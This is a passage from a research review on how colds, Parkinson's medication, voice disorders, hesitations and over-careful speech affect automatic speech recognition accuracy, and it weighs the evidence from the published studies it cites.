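Both of these studies compared different people. An older series recorded the same speakers repeatedly, but very few of them. Tull and Rutledge (1996), in *Analysis of "cold-affected" speech for inclusion in speaker recognition systems*, recorded one man before, during and after colds. His colds changed where in the mouth he formed some sounds and added noise from hoarseness and coughing. He also paused and inserted extra syllables in some sessions but not in others. Tull, Rutledge and Larson (1996), in *Cepstral analysis of "cold-speech" for speaker recognition*, added two men, who counted from one to ten during and after a cold, and again found differences in the spectrum.

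Other respiratory infections also change the voice. *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care*, a 2026 pilot study on detecting acute infections from conversation, lists swelling of the upper airway, altered nasal resonance, weaker breath support and changes in timing. The effects may outlast the infection. *Acoustic Characteristics of Voice and Speech in Post-COVID-19* reports higher jitter and shimmer in people who had had COVID-19 than in a control group, but no difference in average pitch.

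None of these studies measured how many more words a recogniser gets wrong when the speaker has a cold. Wagner and colleagues used a recogniser to locate the speech sounds in the recordings, but did not compare its errors on people with and without colds. Their detection scores can't be used to estimate that difference, because a detector can use any consistent change in the voice, such as lower pitch. A recogniser makes more errors only if the change makes one word resemble another, which lower pitch rarely does in English.

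The best systems in the whispering test by Mansoor and colleagues transcribed speech well without any vocal fold vibration, so hoarseness from a cold should cause them few extra errors. The test doesn't show how well they handle coughing, a blocked nose or pauses for breath. A recogniser that transcribes whispers poorly may also have more trouble when the speaker has a cold.

A phone's check that the speaker is its owner may be more vulnerable. Tull and colleagues, who were studying such checks, worried that a system would treat a customer with a cold as an impostor. Hernández-García and colleagues report that a speaker-identification system made more errors on people who had had sinus surgery than on the comparison group. They also cite a recommendation to update a person's stored voice samples after an operation. That makes sense for a lasting change, but updating the samples during a cold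 could cause errors once the person recovers.

### Levodopa

Levodopa is the main drug for the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. As the disease progresses, many patients alternate between "on" periods, when the medication is working, and "off" periods, when symptoms return. To compare the two, clinicians record patients' speech in the morning after a night without medication, then again once a new dose has taken effect.

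The drug clearly helps movement, but researchers disagree about its effect on speech. *Short-term effect of dopaminergic medication on speech in early-stage Parkinson’s disease* (Tykalova, Novotny and colleagues, 2022) found no change after a dose in any of seven measures, which covered hoarseness, consonants, speed, pauses and variation in pitch and loudness. None changed even in the 30 patients whose movement had improved. *Automatic speech analysis combined with machine learning reliably predicts the motor state* (Thies, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) and *Digital speech biomarkers can measure acute effects of levodopa in Parkinson’s disease* (Sousa, Krýže and colleagues, 2025) did find changes. The table compares the three studies. A higher movement score means worse symptoms, and Thies and colleagues used an older version of the scale.

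| | Tykalova and colleagues | Thies and colleagues | Sousa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60, early stage | 78, early to middle stage | 51, moderate to advanced stage |
| Dose | Usual morning dose | 200 mg | 150 per cent of usual morning dose (280 mg on average) |
| Wait before second recording | 60 to 90 minutes | 30 to 40 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Average movement score, off and on | 29 and 19 (the 30 responders) | 37 and 21 | 46 and 22 |
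| Speech measures that improved | None | Jitter, shimmer, pauses, loudness variation in reading | Pitch variation, control of loudness on a held vowel, average spectrum |
| Speech measures that did not | All seven | Vowel length, articulation rate | Speech rate, pauses |

All three studies used a held vowel, rapid repetition of "pa-ta-ka" and a reading passage, so the tasks probably don't explain the disagreement. Thies and colleagues also asked for a picture description, and found the shorter pauses there. They think the choice of patients matters more. They included only people whose movement score improved by at least 30 per cent, whereas Tykalova and colleagues counted anyone who improved by 20 per cent as a responder.

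The size of the dose may also matter, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tykalova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients took 30 or 50 per cent more than the usual dose with no significant change in speech. They suggest that levodopa has a slow effect as well as a fast one. In early disease, the benefit built up over months of treatment may persist through a single night without medication, so the "off" recording may not capture the patient's untreated speech.

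Sample size may also explain the difference. Thies and colleagues found small changes, mostly between a quarter and a third of the standard deviation of the individual changes. By a rough calculation, a study of 30 responders would detect an effect of that size less than a third of the time. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence against a small effect, though it makes a large one in early disease unlikely.

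The 2025 findings are also uncertain. Thies and colleagues tested 24 features and accepted any difference that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce about one such result, and they found eight, so some of the changes are probably real. But only the increase in loudness variation during reading would have remained significant after a strict correction for 24 tests.

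Practice could explain part of the improvement in either study, because every patient was recorded off medication first. Sousa and colleagues tried to rule this out by recording ten patients twice off medication, 15 minutes apart. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, which shows that the measurements are stable, but the correlation would be just as strong if all ten patients had improved by the same amount on the second attempt.

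A dose probably improves control of the voice slightly in some patients, particularly those whose voices are poor without it. Tykalova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only patients with a poor voice off medication improved, but they also cite two studies of late-stage patients that found no improvement in voice quality. Articulation seems to respond less. A dose can also make some aspects of speech worse. In the patients studied by Sousa and colleagues, speech rate moved further from that of healthy people. The likely cause is dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that often appear when the drug is at its peak.

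These changes may be too small to affect a recogniser. Thies and colleagues found that average pauses in the picture description fell from 305 to 285 milliseconds, which would rarely change an endpointer's decision. Average jitter fell from 0.58 to 0.50 per cent, both within the usual range for healthy voices. Average loudness matters more to a device across the room, but it was not among the seven measures in the 2022 study or the main improvements in the other two.

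Software can nevertheless detect a difference between the two states. A model built by Sousa and colleagues used the change between two recordings of the same patient to identify the direction, off to on or on to off, and was right 80 per cent of the time. Gimeno-Gómez, Solera-Ureña and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relevance of Clinical Assessment Tasks for the Automatic Detection*, trained a detector on 74 Portuguese patients and tested it on patients whose speech was not in the training data. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 88.2 per cent on sentences designed to vary in intonation. The score was close to chance on held vowels, and no version of the detector exceeded about 68 per cent in free conversation.

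That result needs caution because only 25 of the 74 patients had a different movement score after taking their medication. If patients did the unmedicated reading first, the detector may have picked up their greater familiarity with the text in the second reading. Earlier detectors were narrower in scope. *Assessment of Parkinson's Disease Medication State through Automatic Speech Analysis* (2020) relied on each patient's own speech patterns, and *Detecting Effect of Levodopa in Parkinson's Disease Patients Using Sustained Phonemes* (Pah, Motin and colleagues, 2021) used only held sounds from 24 patients.

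Like the studies of colds, these studies measured the voice and not recognition errors. Thies and colleagues also did not test how well human listeners understood the patients. Tonkin and Tourte did measure recognition and found that errors rose quickly even with mild symptoms, but they compared different people and did not separate "on" from "off" recordings.

Researchers could fill this gap with existing recordings. Patients in both the 2022 study and the one by Thies and colleagues read an 80-word passage off and on medication. One reading by each of the 78 patients in the later study would give 6,240 words in each state. Running a current recogniser on those recordings would show whether the dose changes the WER, at least for people reading aloud into a headset microphone in a quiet room.

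### Treating a voice disorder

Recognition results from before and after treatment exist for voice disorders, but they are old. Muhammad, Mesallam and colleagues (2011), in *Formant analysis in dysphonic patients and automatic Arabic digit speech recognition*, built a recogniser for the Arabic words for one to ten from recordings of 40 healthy speakers. It got every word right for ten other healthy speakers. The researchers then tested it on 16 patients before and after treatment.

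| Condition | Patients | Treatment | Words right before | Words right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spasmodic dysphonia | 5 | Surgery | 59% | 62% |
| Sulcus vocalis (a groove along the vocal fold) | 5 | Surgery | 54% | 60% |
| Vocal fold cyst | 2 | Surgery | 72% | 75% |
| Acid reflux reaching the throat | 4 | Medicine | 62% | 65% |

Muhammad and colleagues report that recognition improved in every group, but not significantly. They suggest that treatment can improve a voice in a clinician's judgement without making it much easier for a recogniser. With two to five patients per group and only ten different words, the study could easily have missed a useful gain or shown a three-point gain by chance. The researchers also tried several versions of the recogniser and reported only the best result for each condition, which adds to the uncertainty. They tested no untreated patients, so we don't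 know how much scores would change between two sessions without treatment.

The recogniser's age also limits the study. It modelled each speech sound with hidden Markov models, a statistical method that neural networks have since largely replaced, and it was trained only on healthy people saying ten words. It got 59 per cent of the words right for people with spasmodic dysphonia, even though there were only ten possible words. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the best current recogniser has a word error rate of around 2 per cent on read speech and 5 to 12 per cent on spontaneous speech.

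With a recogniser that good, treatment might make little difference to someone with mild dysphonia, because there would be few errors left to remove. Someone with a severe disorder could gain much more. Researchers could run part of a modern test on the surgery recordings collected by Hernández-García and colleagues. Each session includes about a minute of free speech with a manual transcript, so they could calculate the WER before and after the operation and compare the change with that in the control group. These patients mostly had nose and throat problems, though, so researchers would learn little about spasmodic dysphonia.

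### Other medicines that affect the voice

Doctors usually treat spasmodic dysphonia with botulinum toxin, injected into the muscles of the larynx to weaken the spasms. The voice is often breathy for a week or two, then improves for some months until the spasms return and the patient needs another injection. A recogniser might therefore work well for the same patient in one month and badly in another. Two of the products that Hidalgo Lopez and colleagues tested already had difficulty recognising speakers with the disorder, so these patients would be good candidates for a study that records them throughout the treatment cycle.

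Existing drug studies were not designed to answer this question. *Comparison of botulinum toxin and propranolol for essential and dystonic vocal tremors* used recordings of 15 patients with shaking voices, made before each treatment and three weeks after it began. The patients held only a single vowel, which is enough to measure tremor but gives a recogniser no words to transcribe.

There is even less evidence on how several common medicines affect speech recognition. Inhaled steroids for asthma can cause hoarseness, some antihistamines and antidepressants dry the mouth and throat, and sedatives can slur or slow speech. These effects are likely to cause recognition errors. A sedative, for instance, could blur consonants and lengthen pauses. No studies appear to have tested recognition on the same people on and off these medicines, so there is no sound basis for estimating how many errors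 the medicines cause.

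## Which features of speech predict errors

The studies of colds and levodopa measured how a voice changed but did not count a recogniser's errors. Other researchers take recordings that a recogniser has already transcribed, measure the loudness, speed, pauses and hoarseness of each one, and calculate which measurements are associated with errors.

### How the method works

Simply comparing quiet recordings with loud ones can mislead. The quiet ones might come mostly from a few people who are hard to recognise for other reasons, or might contain harder sentences. A mixed-effects model allows for both possibilities. It extends the model in the previous section, which gave each person a usual error rate:

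WER(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ · loudness(i, j) + β₂ · pauses(i, j) + … + u(i) + v(j) + noise

Here i is the speaker and j the sentence. Each β after the first is a fixed effect, the change in WER when one feature rises by one unit and the other measured features stay the same. The random effects u and v are how far a speaker's or a sentence's error rate lies above or below the average. The model treats the speakers as a random sample from a larger population. It is called "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect.

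The random effects also make overconfident conclusions less likely. If 80 people each read 30 commands, there are 2,400 recordings but only 80 speakers. An analysis that treated every recording as independent could mistake a few unusual speakers for a general pattern. Some models also let the effect of a feature differ from person to person. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) let the effect of reduced pronunciations, in which a speaker weakens or drops a sound, vary by both speaker and word.

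A fixed effect shows association, not cause. Someone with weak breath support may speak quietly and also blur consonants. If the model includes loudness but not consonant clarity, the loudness coefficient will reflect both problems, and turning up the microphone will remove only some of the errors. To address this, researchers can state in advance which factors they assume influence which others. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) does this with three groups of factors: physiological (represented by age and gender), cognitive (a pronunciation score) and external (such as background noise and difficult vocabulary). Its conclusions hold only if the assumed structure is right. Changing only one feature of a recording gives firmer evidence, but few studies do this.

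### Two recognisers from 2004

In *Which words are hard to recognize?*, Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010) applied the method to two of the best research recognisers of the time, one from SRI International and its partners and one from Cambridge University. The recordings were 72 telephone conversations between 144 people, taken from general speech collections rather than from patients. The SRI system had a WER of 18.8 per cent and the Cambridge system 17.0 per cent.

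WER applies to whole utterances, so the researchers devised a version for single words. A word counted as wrong if the recogniser replaced it or left it out. If the recogniser inserted an extra word, that error was divided between the words on either side. Their model then predicted the odds of an error on each word, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of an error.

Ordinary variation in most features of the voice had little effect on errors, but extreme values increased them. Errors were more common when the pitch was very high, the voice was very quiet, or jitter was unusually low or high. Fast speech was also associated with more errors, but the duration of the word had a much larger effect than the speed of the utterance. Words that lasted somewhat longer than average were the easiest to recognise, while extremely drawn-out words were harder.

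Speech recognizers made fewer errors on long words than on short ones, and more errors on words that were improbable in context. Errors came from what Goldwater and colleagues call doubly confusable pairs, words that sound alike and fit the same sentence, such as "ask" and "asked" or "him" and "them". "On" and "off" are another such pair in a command to a light. The number of similar-sounding words in the dictionary mattered surprisingly little.

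Different types of hesitation had very different effects on error rates. In the SRI system, the average error rate for complete words was 18.2 per cent. It was 32.2 per cent for a word just before a broken-off word, and 28.4 per cent for a repeated word other than the last repetition. The last repetition had a below-average error rate of 12.8 per cent, and the error rate for words next to "um" or "uh" did not differ significantly from that for other words.

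Part of that pattern disappeared when the researchers put all the features into one model. The last repetition was no longer easier to recognise, probably because speakers tend to draw out words near a repetition and longer words are easier to recognise. Words before an "um" were harder to recognise than they had seemed, because their length had hidden the difficulty. The worst type of disfluency multiplied the odds of an error by 3.7, which would raise an 18 per cent chance of error to about 45 per cent.

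The SRI system got 19.8 per cent of men's words wrong and 16.7 per cent of women's. Once the combined model allowed for disfluency, word duration and the other features, the difference between men and women was barely significant in the SRI system and not significant in the Cambridge one. Much of the apparent effect of sex therefore seems to reflect how the men in these conversations spoke.

Even with all these features in the model, large differences between speakers remained. The speaker's identity improved the model's predictions more than any other group of features except the measurements of pitch, loudness and timing combined. The same speakers also tended to have high error rates in both systems, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of rates. Something about those voices that the measurements didn't capture was causing errors. The features may also affect speakers differently,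 since the error rate rose steeply with pitch for one speaker but hardly changed for another.

### Older adults reading Alexa commands

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model on speech addressed to a voice assistant. The 83 older adults in the analysis read a fixed list of commands to an Amazon Echo over a video call. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment according to a screening test, and 25 had a diagnosis of dementia. The researchers ran the audio from the Alexa app through two versions of Whisper, small and medium, so the study did not measure the accuracy of Alexa's own recogniser.

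The average WER was about 12 per cent for people with normal cognition, 14 per cent for those with mild impairment and 32 per cent for those with dementia. The first two groups did not differ significantly. The gap between dementia and normal cognition was 20 points in the raw averages and 14 points after adjusting for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice technology.

For people with dementia, recognition was worst on commands that control a device, such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light". The published coefficients imply that their WER was about 25 points higher than that of people with normal cognition on these commands, 12 points higher on questions and 5 points higher on reminders. This may be partly because several of the device commands were very short. A mistake on the word "Alexa" adds 50 points to the WER of "Alexa, pause" but only 12.5 to that of "Alexa, remember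 my daughter's birthday is June first". Longer commands also give a recogniser more context.

Whisper's medium model made fewer errors than the small one for everyone, and the reduction was largest for people with dementia. By the same coefficients, the gap between the groups was roughly 22 points with the small model and 6 with the medium one. The medium model has about three times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but both can run on a laptop. Cohn and colleagues did not test larger versions, so the gap could be smaller still with the best current recognisers.

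In the recordings, people with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch than people with normal cognition, and their voices had more shimmer (unevenness in loudness). They also had a lower pause ratio (the share of the recording that is silent). This was unexpected because earlier research linked dementia with more pausing. Cohn and colleagues suggest that most speakers left a gap after "Alexa" and that people with dementia may have left a shorter one, but did not test this.

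Three of these features predicted errors across the two versions of Whisper: more shimmer, lower loudness and a lower pause ratio. Recordings with more silence had fewer errors, according to the results table (coefficient −0.02, t = −4.96), although one sentence in the paper's discussion gives the opposite direction. If a speaker runs "Alexa" into the next word, both words may be harder to recognise.

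Even if pauses help the recogniser separate words, they could still cause the endpointer on a real device to cut the speaker off. The researchers analysed only recordings that matched the intended command, so if someone paused for so long that Alexa stopped listening, the incomplete command would have dropped out of the analysis.

The three effects are also small. A recording with a pause ratio one standard deviation below average had a WER about two points higher, and a difference of one standard deviation in shimmer or loudness changed WER by about one point. Unless people with dementia differ from other speakers by many standard deviations on these features, the features cannot account for most of the gap. On these figures, the slight improvement in shimmer that some studies found after a dose of levodopa would hardly change a recogniser's accuracy.

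The results also cannot show that a quiet or uneven voice caused the errors, because this second model left out the diagnosis. Age had no detectable effect when diagnosis was in the model, but without it, each additional year of age was associated with a WER about half a point higher. The people with dementia were 78 on average and those with normal cognition 71, so the effect of age probably reflected dementia. The effects of shimmer, loudness and pauses may likewise partly reflect some other aspect of the speech that nobody measured.

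Small coefficients also depend on how the data are analysed. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) used mixed-effects models to study one kind of reduced pronunciation with five recognisers. The effects were at most about three points of WER, and those for Whisper and one other system disappeared when the researchers removed repetition from the data. Whisper's results also violated an assumption of the method, because the differences between predicted and actual error rates were skewed and included too many outliers. Error rates on short commands could easily have the same problem, since most will be zero and a few very high.

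The 32 per cent figure for dementia probably understates the difficulty of everyday use. Participants read from a script, so they did not have to remember a command or find the words for it. The researchers excluded the people with the most severe impairment and two further participants with dementia who had so much trouble producing the wake word that Alexa captured very few of their commands. Reading aloud may also have hidden problems in the group with mild impairment. Cohn and colleagues cite an earlier study of read commands in which the WER was 22 per cent for people with normal cognition and 27 per cent for those with mild impairment.

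### Broken words and loose articulation in conversation

Neither of these studies measured how precisely people formed their sounds, which is an obvious possible explanation for the remaining differences between speakers. Wormald and Harrington (2026) examined this in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, using about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. They used CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe hesitations as well as words. The average word error rate (WER) was 9.88 per cent. Nine of the men had rates between about 6 and 8.5 per cent, but the full range was 3.06 to 32.39 per cent.

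The number of hesitations was a poor predictor of errors. CrisperWhisper transcribed 93 per cent of "um"s and "uh"s correctly, and the man who hesitated most had about an average number of errors because most of his hesitations were "um"s and "uh"s. Accuracy fell to between 73 and 78 per cent when speakers repeated or abandoned a phrase, and to between 30 and 56 per cent when they repeated or broke off a single word.

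Speaking rate was no better at predicting errors. The man with the fewest errors spoke at 5.7 syllables per second and the man with the most at 6.0. The first still articulated very precisely. The second had what phoneticians call a lax vocal tract, meaning that his tongue and lips often did not fully reach their target positions and some sounds disappeared. He also held his tongue unusually far forward and often broke off words. Another man with the same lax, fronted articulation had a word error rate above 14 per cent. The fastest speaker had a similar rate, but Wormald and Harrington attribute many of his errors to his regional accent.

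The researchers conclude that no single feature predicts errors and that several acting together cause them. That is plausible, and it may be relevant to dysarthria, in which imprecise consonants often occur alongside abnormal timing. But the evidence is a close description of a few people. The study had 13 speakers, only two of whom had markedly lax articulation, so it cannot separate the effect of articulation from that of tongue position or broken words. The researchers also made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output, which may have led them to overlook some errors.

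The low accuracy on broken words would matter less for an assistant than for a verbatim transcript. If a user says "turn off the bed- the kitchen light", a recogniser that omits "bed-" makes an error by CrisperWhisper's standard but gives the assistant a cleaner command. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, another system based on Whisper, on about 5,300 slips of the tongue. WhisperX was more likely to produce a corrected transcript when the speaker stopped partway through the mistaken word than when the speaker finished it. For wrong word choices, the difference was 43 percentage points.

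### Which predictors have lasted

Recognisers have changed completely since 2004, but several of the same features are still associated with errors. *What the Filler?* (Wepner, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) tested nine recent recognisers and 54 human listeners on 46 hesitant utterances from Austrian German conversations. The recognisers got 19.3 per cent of the words wrong and the listeners 9.2 per cent. Both made more errors on short words, fast speech, pronunciations far from the dictionary form, and sentences that the speaker abandoned halfway.

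In the same study, Wepner and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they replaced each "um" with silence and played every utterance both with and without it. Removing the "um" made no significant difference to errors in the surrounding words. Since nothing else in the recording had changed, this is better evidence about cause than any of the regression results. It suggests that errors in sentences containing an "um" are more likely to come from the abandoned grammar or hurried words around it than from the "um" itself.

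The table compares the 2004 systems with the later ones.

| Feature | Recognisers from 2004 | Newer recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet voice | More errors at the extreme | More errors with Whisper small, almost no effect with Whisper medium |
| Uneven voice | More errors at extreme jitter | Small effect of shimmer; jitter matters only with Whisper small |
| High pitch | More errors at the extreme | No clear effect on read commands |
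| Fast speech | More errors | More errors in Austrian German; no consistent pattern among the 13 British men |
| "Um" and "uh" | More errors on the word before | No effect on surrounding words |
| Broken-off words | Many more errors on the word before | Low accuracy on the broken words themselves |

Loudness and voice quality seem to matter less now that recognisers have improved. The difference between the two versions of Whisper and the best systems' results on whispered speech both suggest this. None of these studies tested very quiet speech across a noisy room, which may still be a problem.

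Pronunciation has remained important. *What's so complex about conversational speech?* (2024) compared an older design based on hidden Markov models with newer transformer networks on the same Austrian German conversations. The newer systems handled varied pronunciation less well when used without training on that collection, and they needed longer utterances to do well. Both weaknesses matter for voice assistants, whose users mostly give short commands. Pitch also still had some influence. One-word utterances, about 30 per cent of the collection, were easier to recognise when the pitch was flat, so a user who repeats "stop" with a strong rise or fall may make it harder to recognise. Experiments on deliberate emphasis test this more directly.

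Tobin and colleagues examined nine possible reasons why recognisers make more errors on conversation than on reading aloud in a group of 27 people with speech disorders. The linguistic content of the utterances affected accuracy most, more than the unusual features of the speech. With an off-the-shelf recogniser, more severe disorders were also associated with more errors in both reading and conversation. Short, familiar phrasing might therefore help some of these speakers more than trying to sound clearer, although a command of only one or two words gives the recogniser little context.

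## Experiments on emphatic and over-careful speech

When a device misrecognises a command, people often repeat it more slowly and clearly, or put extra stress on the word it got wrong. Researchers have warned since the early 1990s that this hyperarticulation can cause more errors. Experiments show fairly consistently that people do change their speech, but the evidence that the changes cause errors is weaker, and most of it comes from recognisers that are now decades old.

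### How people speak to a device

*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared how 117 people, adults and children aged 7 to 12, spoke to an Amazon Echo and to a human experimenter. Both followed the same script, with the same questions and staged mistakes, such as appearing unsure whether they had heard "bead" or "beat".

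Adults and children both spoke in longer, higher-pitched sentences to Alexa. After a staged mistake by either listener, they lengthened the sentence and raised their pitch further. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, most of all when correcting Alexa, while adults mainly lengthened their sentences. Cohn and colleagues think that children have learned to expect problems, and cite a study in which a voice assistant responded correctly to only half the queries from children aged 5 to 10. Sentences to Alexa were longer even when it had heard the speaker correctly, so an assistant probably receives some over-careful speech without having made a mistake.

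In an earlier experiment, reported in *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments*, Cohn and Zellou (2021) had 53 young adults read sentences such as "The word is bat" to recorded voices, one human and one Alexa's. Participants spoke more slowly to Alexa, and at a higher and more varied pitch, but the differences were less than a tenth of a syllable per second in speed and less than a tenth of a semitone in pitch. They spoke about 2.6 decibels louder in the exchanges than when reading the sentences alone, whether the listener was Alexa or the human.

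The Alexa voice and the human voice each "misheard" half of the sentences. Participants then spoke slightly louder, slower and higher, and changed their vowels. For example, if the listener was unsure whether the word was "sock" or "sack", a speaker who had said "sock" would tend to pull its vowel further back in the mouth, away from the vowel of "sack". Participants did this equally for both voices.

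Some of the extra effort seems to depend on whether the device has to recognise the words. In *Vocal Effort in Human Interactions with Voice-AI* (2023), Bradshaw, Perepelytsia and Dellwo recorded 39 Swiss German speakers reading a list of sentences and then saying them to two mock systems, one that supposedly interpreted their speech and another that supposedly identified them by voice. Compared with reading, average pitch rose by a little over half a standard deviation with the first system and by less than a fifth of one with the second. But the first system had a female voice and the second a male one, and participants' pitch moved towards the voice they were hearing, so imitation could explain part of the difference.

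### How people correct a mistake

For *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (1998), Oviatt, Levow and colleagues asked 20 people to register for conferences and rent cars by speaking to a computer. A hidden assistant ran the system, and software inserted errors at random in about a fifth of the entries. The screen then showed either question marks or the wrong words, for instance "Sport Coupe" when the user had said "Nancy Green". The user had to repeat the entry once or twice before the system accepted it. The study produced about 638 pairs of recordings of the same person saying the same words before and after an error.

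Most of the change was in timing. An average entry grew from about 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, partly because people paused more often and for longer. They also stumbled less, with disfluencies falling from 0.65 to 0.40 per 100 words. In about 6 per cent of repetitions, they clearly changed how they pronounced a sound. Nearly all of those changes were towards careful speech, such as releasing a final "t" that they had previously left unreleased.

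In 96 of the pairs, the computer had got only one word or syllable wrong, and the user emphasised that part. The table compares these corrections with the changes across whole entries.

| Feature | Whole entry repeated | One word or syllable corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the speech itself | +8.5% | +18% on the corrected part, +9% elsewhere |
| Number of pauses | +44% | +113% next to the corrected part |
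| Total length of pauses | +40% | +149% next to the corrected part, +9% elsewhere |
| Highest pitch | No significant change | +3%, unless the corrected part came last |
| Loudness | Up 0.3 to 0.4 decibels | Up 0.7 decibels on the corrected part |

People tend to think of stress as loudness and pitch, but here the pauses around the word changed far more than either.

About 22 per cent of errors also visibly amused or annoyed people, who usually smiled or laughed, and absurd substitutions like "Sport Coupe" drew the most reactions. Yet speech changed about the same amount after every type of error, so the changes probably came more from the effort to be understood than from emotion. The frequency of errors may matter more than their type. In earlier work by the same group, when errors affected 6.5 per cent of utterances, people changed only their timing. At 20 per cent, they also pronounced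 sounds more clearly and let their pitch drop slightly lower.

In interviews afterwards, 70 per cent of the participants said that changing how they spoke had helped to correct errors. It had made no difference, because whether the software produced an error did not depend on their speech. With a real assistant, a second attempt may succeed for some other reason, such as a passing car having gone, and the user may credit the careful pronunciation and use it again.

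Stent, Huffman and Brennan (2008), in *Adapting speaking after evidence of misrecognition*, found that speakers adjust particular sounds when a dialogue system mishears them. As Cohn and Zellou describe the results, when the system misheard a word such as "deed", whose vowel is made with the tongue high, speakers raised the tongue further when they repeated the word.

A German experiment found almost no change in speech when people repeated a word. In *Speech Enhancement Patterns in Human-Robot Interaction* (Kudera, Zahner-Ritter and colleagues, 2023), participants taught a supposed robot words such as "Abakus" (abacus) in German and English. The robot repeated two-thirds of the words in a questioning tone, and participants then had to say them again. Across 41 speakers, neither the average pitch nor the quality of the stressed vowels changed significantly. The vowels also did not lengthen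 significantly, going from 142 to 143 milliseconds in German and from 125 to 126 in English.

Kudera and colleagues suggest that people pronounced the word the same way both times because they thought the robot would compare the two versions. There are two other possible explanations: the instructions asked participants to pronounce each word clearly the first time, which left them less room to exaggerate, and the robot repeated the correct word, so they had no wrong sound to correct. The researchers also measured vowels and pitch but not pauses, which had changed the most in the 1998 experiment. The result suggests that a polite request for confirmation may provoke less hyperarticulation, but it doesn't rule out hyperarticulation after a real error.

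### Does careful speech cause more errors?

Oviatt and colleagues warned of a "cycle of recognition failure". Soltau, Metze and Waibel, in *Compensating for Hyperarticulation by Modeling Articulatory Properties* (2002), describe how it would work: an error leads the user to hyperarticulate, the recogniser makes more errors on that speech, and the user exaggerates further. The 1998 experiment with the hidden assistant could not test this because it used no recogniser.

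Oviatt and colleagues cited *Human-Machine Problem Solving Using Spoken Language Systems (SLS)* (Shriberg, Wade and Price, 1992) as evidence that hyperarticulation harms recognition. Participants planned air travel using a working recogniser, and a listener who did not know how well the recogniser had done rated each utterance as natural, somewhat hyperarticulated or strongly hyperarticulated. Among the 13 people who produced at least three natural and three strongly hyperarticulated utterances, the word error rate was significantly higher on the strongly hyperarticulated ones.

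However, the sentences in the two styles were not the same. People tend to hyperarticulate after an error, so the careful utterances probably included many repeats of sentences that the recogniser had already failed on, some of which would have been hard to recognise in any style.

Shriberg and colleagues also told some people not to over-pronounce. On a scale from 0 (all natural) to 1 (all strongly hyperarticulated), the 12 people who were told this averaged 0.22, compared with 0.60 for the 12 who were not. Their WER was 18.1 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for the other group, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The advised group also produced more broken-off words and "um"s, which may have offset some of the benefit.

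Errors did not build up over time either. Among 24 people who completed two travel-planning tasks, the average WER fell from 20.4 per cent in the first task to 16.1 per cent in the second. Those who started with the most errors improved the most, and they also switched to word sequences that were more predictable to the recogniser. Some of their improvement may be due to an unusually bad first session.

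Soltau and Waibel, in *On the Influence of Hyperarticulated Speech on Recognition Performance* (1998), provide better evidence that over-careful speech harms recognition, because their speakers said the same words in both styles. They chose pairs of German words that a recogniser often confused, such as "Mut" (courage) and "Wut" (rage). Speakers first read the words normally. The researchers then told them that the computer had confused, say, "Mut" with "Wut", and asked them to repeat the word up to three times. For 20 test speakers, accuracy fell from 80.5 per cent on normal speech to 74.7 per cent on the corrections.

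Speakers varied widely around that average. Twelve of the 20 lost about 10 points of accuracy, two gained about 7, and the other six changed by less than 5. Those twelve had lengthened their speech sounds by roughly a quarter to a third, while the two who gained had hardly lengthened theirs. Raised pitch was also associated with a larger loss.

The recogniser's assumptions about timing seem to have been part of the problem. When the researchers adjusted them using normally spoken single words, accuracy on the careful words rose from 71.6 to 74.7 per cent. In a later study, *Specialized Acoustic Models for Hyperarticulated Speech* (2000), the same two researchers again found a significant loss of accuracy and tried to reduce it with models made for this speaking style.

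Even these figures do not imply an endless cycle of failed repetitions, since an accuracy of 74.7 per cent means that about three careful repetitions in four would succeed. The success rate would be lower for words that the recogniser had just missed, because those are harder than average, but most users would still be understood after a few attempts. Repeating a word can therefore be worthwhile even if the repetition is slightly less likely to succeed than the first attempt.

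The test was also unusually hard. The recogniser had a vocabulary of 60,000 words, treated them all as equally likely, and received each one in isolation, so it could identify a word only by its sound. In a sentence, the surrounding words also help, and Vertanen, in *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections* (2006), found little harm to recognition when people repeated whole sentences. Twenty-four people read 42 newspaper sentences aloud, then read them again to what they believed was a dictation program. The program displayed staged errors, which the users corrected by repeating a word, a phrase or the whole sentence. Vertanen later ran the recordings through three real recognisers.

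Users began to hyperarticulate before any errors had occurred. In the sentences they later had to repeat in full, their speaking rate fell from 4.3 syllables per second in the plain reading to 3.8 when they thought the computer was listening, and to about 3.6 in the corrections. They also spoke more quietly when correcting, unlike the speakers in the American studies. On the second reading of all the sentences, WER fell from 22.5 to 18.5 per cent for Dragon NaturallySpeaking and from 19.9 to 18.9 per cent for HTK, a research recogniser. It stayed at about 31 per cent for Microsoft's recogniser. Error rates on whole-sentence corrections were also similar to or lower than the original rates.

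Practice could explain some of this, but Vertanen also compared 698 pairs of recordings in which the same person said the same words normally and with some hyperarticulation. Microsoft's recogniser and HTK did slightly worse on the hyperarticulated recordings, and Dragon did slightly better.

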